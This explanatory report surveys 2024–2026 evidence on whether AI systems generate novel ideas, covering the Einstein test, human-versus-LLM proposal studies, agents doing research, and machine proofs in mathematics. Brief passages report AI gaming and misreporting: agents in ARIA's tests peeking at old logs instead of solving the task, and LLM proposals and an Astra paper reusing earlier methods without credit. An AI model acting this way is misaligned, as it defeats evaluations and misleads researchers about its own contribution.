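Hassabis has proposed a test for this kind of creativity. In the September 2025 interview, he suggested giving a system only the knowledge available in 1901 and seeing whether it could find special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. In February 2026 he changed the cutoff to 1911 and the target to general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, and said that a system that succeeded would be AGI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. In October he returned to the special relativity version, Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports. He kept the basic test but shortened his forecast for AGI. In 2025 he expected it in five to ten years, and by October 2026 in two to three, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

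In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that LLMs can find patterns in data and are rapidly learning to derive conclusions from assumptions, but can't invent the assumptions. His example is general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity fitted the observations almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, so Zahavy thinks it would have kept Newton's theory and added a planet. He accepts that an AI could have noticed that Newton's physics clashed with the theory of electromagnetism, which is what bothered Einstein. That is a serious concession, because a system could try to resolve such a contradiction even when the theory fits the observations.

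Zahavy also thinks an LLM could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. One of the most important was that acceleration mimics gravity, which Einstein had published by 1911. The 1911 version of the test would therefore give the model part of the insight it is supposed to reach on its own.

The 1901 version avoids this but would be harder to judge. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it, while Einstein replaced the whole framework. A system that proposed Lorentz's answer would explain the result without having Einstein's idea, so the judges would need to decide beforehand whether that counts.

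Researchers have begun to train models on old text, so far only on a small scale. Michael Hla trained one with 3.3 billion adjustable values on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before 1900. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that the model showed flashes of the right ideas but no real understanding. Talkie, one of the largest such models, has 13 billion adjustable values and was trained on 260 billion tokens, but its text runs to 1930, well after both theories appeared, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

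Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Talkie's developers avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages, because these can insert present-day facts into old documents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) notes that the model GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions by training on answers that modern LLMs had written. Even the wording of the task could reveal the answer. For example, asking a system to reconsider whether time passes at the same rate for everyone would supply much of Einstein's insight.

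If a system passed without any such help, relativity would be new to the system though not to the world, and by Boden's reasoning, being new to the system is what matters for judging how it thinks. That result would be strong evidence against the claim that LLMs can only rearrange what people have written. The judges would have to count the failures too. If the system produced ten thousand theories and one was relativity, they would recognise it only because they already knew the answer, and the system would have shown little of the taste that Raju has in mind. Passing also wouldn't establish AGI by most definitions, since the same system might be unable to learn a new job.

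Failure would tell us less than success, because a model limited to old text has far less to learn from than a modern LLM and might fail because it is bad at physics in general. Einstein had read much less than either model, but that is evidence about how efficiently people learn, not about whether machines can have new ideas. Almost every physicist alive in 1905 had access to the same journals as Einstein and also failed to find special relativity.

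Chen and colleagues make this last point against anyone who demands discoveries like Einstein's before calling a machine generally intelligent. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk similarly objected that Hassabis's test describes superintelligence. Hassabis can reply that he defines AGI as having all human cognitive abilities, and a human brain did produce relativity. But if the comparison is with a typical person, Chen and colleagues are right that failing the Einstein test wouldn't disqualify a machine.

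A smaller version would suit that comparison better. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes tests in which AI agents explore simulated worlds and try to work out their hidden rules. The rules aren't published anywhere, so a model can't have read them, and ordinary people could attempt the same task. Leaks are still a problem. In early runs, some agents that could see old logs tried to inspect previous attempts instead of investigating the simulated world.

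## Experiments comparing human and machine ideas

Several research teams have compared machines with ordinary researchers, who are a more realistic standard than Einstein. In most of these experiments, both sides propose research projects and experts score the proposals.

### Scores for proposals

Si, Yang and Hashimoto ran the first large comparison for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They recruited 104 researchers in natural-language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both. All the ideas were about prompting, or better ways to word instructions to an LLM. Writers spent 5.5 hours on average and received $300, plus a $1,000 bonus if their idea was among the five best.

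The machine's ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. For each topic, the system looked up relevant papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, discarded near-duplicates and compared the rest in pairs to rank them. Si and colleagues took 49 ideas from the top of this ranking, and Si chose a second set of 49 by hand. An LLM then rewrote every proposal, human or machine, in the same style so that the writing wouldn't reveal the source. In a small check, experts guessed the source correctly only half the time, no better than chance.

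Reviewers gave the machine's top-ranked ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The machine ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but neither difference was statistically significant. The machine ideas that Si chose by hand scored higher, averaging 5.81 for novelty and 5.34 overall, compared with 4.68 overall for the human ideas.

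The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Most writers (37 of 49) came up with their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The machine's ideas were selected as the best from a large pool. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends that such comparisons report how many ideas each side generated and how it selected them.

Reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviews to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An average over hundreds of reviews can still show a real difference, but the score of any single idea is unreliable.

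### Scores after someone has tried the idea

In a second experiment, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out the proposals. Participants chose topics they knew, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned each a human or machine idea without saying which it was. Participants could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. The 43 people who finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with machine ideas, each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

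| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the machine ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The machine ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the machine ideas looked better on paper than they turned out to be, and weaker evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

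The gap seems to exist mainly because reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work. Several assumed that it would, and said the idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results. They also noticed problems that had not been apparent in the proposals, such as heavy computing requirements or a missing comparison with an obvious rival method.

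Some machine proposals also required more work than anyone could do in three months. Six of them included evaluations by people, often experts or native speakers of several languages, and the participants used automatic scoring instead. A reviewer had been excited by one of these proposals because it would use native speakers. However, the gap remained when Si and colleagues left out all six.

The selection process may also have contributed. A system that picks the most attractive of about 200 proposals will partly pick the ones that sound good, and those will tend to disappoint when tested. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because testing an idea doesn't change how new it is. Reviewers may give higher novelty scores to ideas they like for other reasons, and in the first study, novelty and overall scores were strongly correlated.

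### Unacknowledged borrowing

Reviewers may also overrate novelty because they don't know of an earlier paper with the same idea. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that machine-written research was copied and to look for the originals. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals made with Si and colleagues' software, four examples Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers.

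In 12 of the 50 cases (24%), the experts found that the method matched earlier work or borrowed heavily from it without credit, and the researchers behind that work agreed. Counting another six cases, in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the earlier researchers, would bring the total to 36%. One of Si and colleagues' published examples followed a 2023 paper step by step but used new terms, such as "resonance graph" for "weighted adjacency matrix". The software's own check for copying removed only about 1% of proposals.

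The experts did not examine any human proposals, so the study can't show that machines borrow more than people do. Researchers sometimes reinvent a method they have never read about. Telling the experts to expect copying probably made them more suspicious. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier work lowered the similarity score by at least two points out of five. The 24% figure includes these corrections. It could also be too low, because the experts had limited time to search.

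Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the machine ideas in both of Si and colleagues' experiments and 40 of the 50 documents in Gupta and Pruthi's study. The model is now several generations old, so these figures shouldn't be used to describe the models of late 2026.

### Comparisons with newer models

The closest recent comparison of proposals uses newer models, though not the strongest ones. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six LLMs with access to research published up to the end of 2025 proposed projects in four areas of AI. Eleven reviewers scored 96 of these proposals and 96 papers that researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the machine proposals averaged 39 overall and the human papers 49. The gap was widest for expected success, where the machine proposals scored 50 and the human papers 71.

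Scores differed a good deal between models. Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, averaged only 23 overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 47, close to the human papers, and scored higher than they did on the value of the contribution but not on expected success. The sample included only about 16 of its proposals.

This comparison favours the humans, because someone had already tried the ideas in the published papers and thought the results worth reporting. The blinding was also weak, since reviewers identified 86% of the machine proposals as machine-written, although they wrongly suspected 39% of the human papers too. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four experts recognised between 72% and 84% of machine-written proposals, depending on the model. In both studies, reviewers with a low opinion of machine research could therefore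 have marked down the proposals they recognised.

One smaller study found no difference. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) describes a fairly small model trained to write proposals resembling later research. Graduate students compared 60 of its proposals with proposals based on published papers. They preferred the model's proposal in 25 pairs and the paper-based one in 25, and rated the other ten as ties. But both proposals in a pair addressed the same research question, so the model did not have to find a question worth asking.

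Some studies avoid the cost of expert reviewers by having LLMs judge the ideas, which can reverse the result. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that LLM judges rated machine-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts preferred the questions from real papers.

### Agents working on unpublished questions

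Scoring a proposal doesn't measure the ideas that researchers need later, when an experiment fails. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole projects. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas LLMs adopt, and the other about detecting when a model is given data unlike the data it was built for.

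An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on each question, with $3,000 for using the model and extra money for computing. A researcher from each original team then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were sensible, and the researchers said they had started with similar ones themselves. But the agents rejected these hypotheses after small, weak tests and settled for less interesting claims. The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers scored higher for originality (3 and 2 out of 4) than for quality (2 and 1).

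The agents also used automated reviewers, which raised many of the criticisms the researchers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, even though both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a lack of creative problem solving, but some of them think the cause was faulty reasoning or getting stuck on an early conclusion.

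Two cases can't show how often agents fail, and the study had no human comparison group. The original teams had worked for months, and nobody knows how well a good researcher would have done in six days. The graders also knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. These biases could explain a narrow rejection but are less likely to explain scores this low.

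A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software failed in much the same way. Sol used real data, while Opus had relied mostly on artificial data. But Sol spent most of its $3,000 budget trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly, and the money ran out in just over two days. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

### Creativity tests and writing

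Psychologists use standard tests to measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten words that are as different from one another as possible.

LLMs have sometimes matched or beaten the average person on the Alternative Uses Task, according to *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026). But *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) cites some experiments in which people did better and others in which machines did, and suggests that differences in method explain the conflicting results.

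Even a clear win would show only part of what people mean by creativity. As *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) explains, the words in the Divergent Association Task don't have to serve any purpose, so someone could do well by picking nouns at random from a dictionary. The Alternative Uses Task dates from the 1960s, so LLMs' training data probably includes many published answers to it.

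There is little evidence on creative writing, and most of it is old. Gupta and Pruthi cite two studies from 2024, both of models that developers have since replaced. Porter and Machery found that people struggle to tell machine-written poems from human ones. Lu and colleagues found that LLM writing contains many word-for-word matches with text on the web, so a poem can pass as human without being very original.

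### The average idea, the best idea and the variety

Every idea a model suggests can score above the human average, and the model can still give a group fewer ideas to choose from. Suppose ten people each suggest a different use for an old shoe, and a judge scores the suggestions for originality. The scores are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 10, an average of 5. A model that is asked the same question ten times suggests a plant pot six times, a bird feeder three times and a pencil holder once. The plant pot and bird feeder each score 7, and the pencil holder scores 6.

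| | Ten people | Model asked ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 6.9 |
| Best score | 10 | 7 |
| Different ideas | 10 | 3 |

Someone who needs one decent idea is better off asking the model. But if all ten people replaced their own answers with the model's, the group would lose its two best ideas and have only three left. *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, a study cited in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), reports this kind of trade-off in its title.

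People also repeat one another, but not very often. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) draws on data from 109 people who suggested 604 uses for a shoe, such as a hamster bed. Of these suggestions, 532 were unique, although some may be the same idea in different words.

In Si and colleagues' first experiment, the model generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct, even though the instructions listed its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them. One person would also run out of ideas long before 4,000, so it is fairer to compare a model with a whole research community. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) made that comparison using 219,655 ideas from five LLMs in five agent systems. The machine ideas were more alike than human papers in the same area, and they stayed closer to the papers the agents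 had started from.

LLMs seem more likely than human researchers to propose ideas that connect separate lines of research. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers, identified earlier work that each had probably built on, and asked nine LLMs for a new idea based on the same earlier work. A need to connect separate lines of research was the starting point for 12% of the human ideas and, depending on the LLM, 47% to 64% of the LLM ideas. This fits the suspicion that LLMs rely heavily on what Boden called combinational creativity. But the LLMs were told to look for gaps across several papers, which encourages such connections, and the human researchers had no such instructions. An LLM also classified the ideas, though it agreed well with human checkers on a sample.

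Variety also depends on how people use the models. Zhong and colleagues measured how little each proposal shared with similar ones in the same set. For research on machine-learning systems, a model called K2 Horizon scored 49% when it could propose anything and 83% when each proposal had an assigned topic. Human papers scored 85%. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because 300 proposals have fewer chances to overlap than 5,188 papers. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, a 2026 paper, reports that one of two agents tried a wider range of ways to analyse data than teams of human researchers did.

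In Zhong and colleagues' blind review, machine proposals that resembled no 2026 paper scored 47 for expected success, while those that resembled one scored 54. The unusual proposals seem weaker on average, though a few could still be good ideas that researchers have overlooked.

If testing takes little effort, the best idea matters more than the average one. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas for improving AI models and tested them automatically. The best of the 50 could beat the method the models started from, but the experiment included no human ideas for comparison. Where no program can measure success, people have to do the testing, and the 43 projects in Si and colleagues' second experiment took more than 4,000 hours of work.

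## Discoveries made by machines in mathematics and science

Most research ideas take a long time to test, but a computer can check a mathematical proof written out in enough detail. This is one reason machines have produced their strongest new results in mathematics, most of them since May 2026. Whether such a result shows that a machine produced a new idea depends on who posed the problem, what the system added to earlier work and how well anyone has checked the result.

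### Generating proofs and checking them

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that other experts can fill in. A formal proof, written in a programming language such as Lean, includes every step, each simple enough for a computer to check. Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow work for specialists, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that AI systems became much better at it in the summer of 2026. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in about 13 million lines of code.

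A system can use Lean to search for a proof in a loop:

1. People, or a model they supervise, write the statement in Lean.
2. The model proposes a proof, or part of one.
3. Lean accepts the proof or reports an error.
4. The model repairs the error or tries another approach.
5. The loop ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the budget runs out.

Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts. In 500 attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and Lean can identify it with little computation. Without such a checker, a mathematician would have to read 500 plausible proofs, about 495 of them wrong. The checker must also be very accurate. If it accepted just 1% of the wrong proofs, it would pass about five of them along with the five or so correct ones.

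This is much harder where tests are slow or unreliable. A drug company can't run 500 clinical trials to find the one good compound. TechSpot notes that the same limit applies to reinforcement learning.

A checker doesn't supply good candidates, though. If a proof takes 30 steps and there are ten plausible choices at each, there are 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences, far too many to try. The loop works only if the model's guesses are already much better than random.

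### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of mathematical problems, some easy and some central to whole fields. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose the unsolved ones he thought most significant and difficult. He picked 68, about a tenth of those still open in August 2026. Each had to be a problem whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it.

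Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems and four other models solved none. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no internet access, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various set-ups, and it solved three more problems. The table covers all its attempts at the five.

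| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra could solve two of the problems dependably and three some of the time. More computing did not help with the rest. Astra failed in all 172 attempts at them, and those attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

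Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra disproved this. Erdős posed the problem and a program checked the answer, but Astra had to discover that the conjecture was false and find a proof. Nobody had published a solution it could have copied. Epoch left it to mathematicians to judge how original the methods were.

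Requiring every proof in Lean may hide some successes. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* notes that in May the company had published a model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, on distances between points. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised. Astra may have had the right idea for some problems but run out of money before formalising it.

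By 29 October, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from proofs that OpenAI released in October, which a newer model had produced. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark began.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether they can break down, with a smooth flow speeding up without limit in a finite time. Two of the four versions in the official formulation require a proof that this never happens when no outside force acts on the fluid. The other two require an example in which it does happen, and allow an outside force.

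OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answers the second pair with a vortex that narrows and speeds up without limit, although the force on it stays smooth. OpenAI's staff assigned the versions of the problem to separate groups of agents on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The staff then moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful insights between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began.

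The agents also benefited from a long human research programme. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found that the Euler equations can break down in a spinning cylinder, a result that Quanta Magazine treats as a turning point. More recently, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa laid out a method for designing an outside force that triggers a breakdown. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used that method and AI tools in a proof for the Euler equations with a force, which they released on 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI "finished the job".

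NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that Buckmaster suspects OpenAI knew more about his work than it has admitted. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. But it says the proofs differ significantly, and its own Euler result has no outside force.

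The broad strategy for Navier–Stokes therefore seems to have come from people, while the agents found a previously unpublished construction that works despite friction. Finding it took more than routine calculation, but it isn't a new way of thinking about fluids.

Mathematicians have mostly accepted the result but found it disappointing. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that "the Clay problem is settled" (Clay is the institute that offers the prize) but the main problem is not. Most experts want to know whether the equations can break down without an outside force, and three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't show that they do. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page proof.

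Howlett writes that the LLM, in a sense, found a loophole in the question. But according to OpenAI, its staff had assigned the versions with a force to some of the groups, so the model was not solely responsible for that choice. Howlett's objection also doesn't apply to the Euler result, which concerns the version without a force.

### What a Lean check establishes

A proof that nobody has formalised is an argument in words, and LLMs can write convincing arguments that are wrong. Mathematicians make mistakes too. According to Quanta Magazine, the startup Axiom Math reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages.

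Once Lean has accepted a formal proof, the main remaining risk is that the statement proved is not the one intended. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone translating it wrote "odd numbers" instead of "primes", Lean would accept an easy proof of the mistranslated statement, and the conjecture would still be open. People therefore have to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem and that the code contains no unjustified assumptions.

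The Navier–Stokes proof shows why the written paper needs checking as well. Its Lean code ran as expected, which is why few mathematicians doubt the result. But *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, reports that the code doesn't match the paper. For one estimate in the paper, the Lean version proves a weaker statement. The code therefore doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct.

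Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who struggle through the paper are studying an argument that nobody has fully checked.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answered one problem, the model produced work OpenAI thought worth publishing on about 9% of the problems.

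About a third of the results came with formal proofs. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the others may contain errors, and the mathematicians who advised it on the release have not endorsed the results. It also withheld the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Without them, the model's contribution is harder to judge, because a prompt can contain a suggested method as well as the problem.

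One of the formalised results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are very hard to find. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper presenting the proof "horribly written", with many irrelevant citations. But she also said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a way of representing information), which she did not recognise as either of two standard codes.

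This is the best evidence so far that a machine has produced an unfamiliar mathematical idea. It is provisional, since Moshkovitz had spent only an evening with the paper and Aaronson thought no human yet understood the proof. People were also making progress on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

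Some results went against expert opinion. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation, given a suitable source of yes-or-no answers. Most researchers expected that it could not, but the model's paper argues that it can. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain logic problems. Computer scientists had long assumed the hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers depend on it.

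OpenAI released a Lean proof of that result. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the experts now studying it include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, but they stress that their involvement doesn't certify the disproof. If these results hold up, they are evidence against Wolf's view that LLMs are obedient students who can't question what they have learned. They are weaker evidence if the prompts told the model to try both answers.

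### Yang–Mills and the physicists' check

Also on 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had solved half of another Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experimental results extremely well. The first half of the problem is to prove that the theory is mathematically sound. The second, known as the mass gap, is to show that it predicts no massless particles.

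A committee of five physicists accepted the proof of the first half on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the roughly one million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, only great complexity. He believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. On that account, the main idea came from a human, and the model did an enormous amount of difficult work to carry it out.

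### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Credit is harder to assign in biology. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). But a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

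Both statements could be true, because "discover" covers noticing the system, proposing what it does, designing an experiment and confirming the result. If the group had already worked out what the system does and told Claude, Claude contributed little to the central idea. If the group shared puzzling observations and Claude proposed an explanation they had missed, Claude had an important idea about a system people had found. If Claude reached its conclusion without using anything the group had shared, both could have discovered the system independently, though the group would still have a claim to have been first.

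Comparing dated records of what the group told Claude, what Claude proposed and which experiments followed would decide between these possibilities. Another experiment on the enzymes could confirm the explanation without showing who thought of it. Until such records are public, the case is weak evidence that machines can make discoveries in biology. "Helped discover" is a modest claim, and the group's account doesn't contradict it.

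### How people do mathematics

Sceptics say that people posed all these problems, that the machines found the answers through huge searches, and that the answers contain little new theory. Some of these objections would also apply to human mathematicians.

Nobody thinks Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was less original because he didn't pose the problem. But posing a good problem can also be a major achievement. Khot won one of the top prizes in theoretical computer science in 2014, largely for formulating the Unique Games Conjecture. None of the results above shows a machine doing anything comparable. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, expects that people will still have to decide which results matter and what research should aim for, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

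The objection about search applies best to the work on Navier–Stokes, where the agents produced about 130 billion tokens, enough to take one person roughly 3,000 working years to read. The objection applies less well to the October results, which took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) repeats OpenAI's statement that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of them.

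People also search by trial and error. Mathematicians spent decades on Navier–Stokes, and most of their failed attempts never appeared in a journal. A result found by searching is still new, but it is limited evidence of general intelligence. A system that succeeds because it can check thousands of attempts may do much worse at running a business or raising a child, where nobody can undo a bad attempt and a good one may take years to recognise.

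The complaint about theory has some support. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results in an earlier paper by Astra used ideas from recent publications without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. Outside OpenAI, people often seem to use AI as an assistant. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged AI, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution.

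Most human mathematics also builds on other people's ideas. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to be solved, by completing a programme that Richard Hamilton had begun. Mathematicians rank his proof among the greatest of the age, partly because it introduced tools that others could use. They do not understand the machine proofs well enough to say whether those contain similar tools.

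### What would count as a new framework

The work of Évariste Galois is a useful standard for judging machine discoveries. Mathematicians already knew that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois asked which equations can be solved by formulas, and he answered using groups, a way of describing symmetry that mathematicians and physicists now use in problems unrelated to solving equations. He developed this new framework while working on a question he had inherited, so a machine could also develop one while working on a problem that people had set.

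To meet this standard, a machine would have to introduce a concept that was not in the problem or the earlier literature, and other researchers would have to find it useful elsewhere. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't qualify because its method fails even for the version without an outside force. The Yang–Mills proof doesn't qualify either, because its main techniques come from Balaban. The Unique Games proof is the best candidate, and would qualify if experts confirmed that its code is a new kind of object and then used it to solve other problems.

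A proof of the mass gap might be even stronger evidence. Witten thinks earlier work offers nothing to build on, and he guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". A machine would probably need new ideas to prove it, and these might also help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons. This would be a more open-ended challenge than Hassabis's Einstein test, because nobody knows the answer in advance.

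Recognition could take years in either case. Galois died in 1832, and his main work on equations was not published until 1846. Mathematicians have had the Unique Games proof since October.

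## What machines learn from experience

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge or skill from experience after training has ended. In 2025, AAAI's panel listed the inability to do this among the weaknesses of AI systems, and Hassabis includes it in his list of what AGI still needs. A mathematician who spends a year on a hard proof usually brings more skill to the next problem, but the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture was unchanged by the work, unless OpenAI has since trained it further.

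People who say that machines don't learn as we do may also mean that machines need too much experience. That is a separate complaint from poor memory, because how quickly a learner picks something up doesn't determine how long it remembers it.

### What a model keeps

Suppose an accounting firm uses an LLM as an assistant, and one client always sends invoices in Swiss francs. The assistant could come to know this in four ways.

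| Kind of learning | In the example | How long it lasts | Do deployed systems have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer adjusts the model's values on text that mentions the client | As long as people use that version | Yes, but it stops before release |
| Learning within a session | An employee mentions the francs, and the model takes account of them from then on | Until the session ends | Yes |
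| Notes outside the model | Software saves the remark and shows it to the model next time | As long as someone keeps the file | Yes, in many products |
| Lasting change from experience | The remark changes the model's own values | Potentially for good | Not in the main commercial LLMs |

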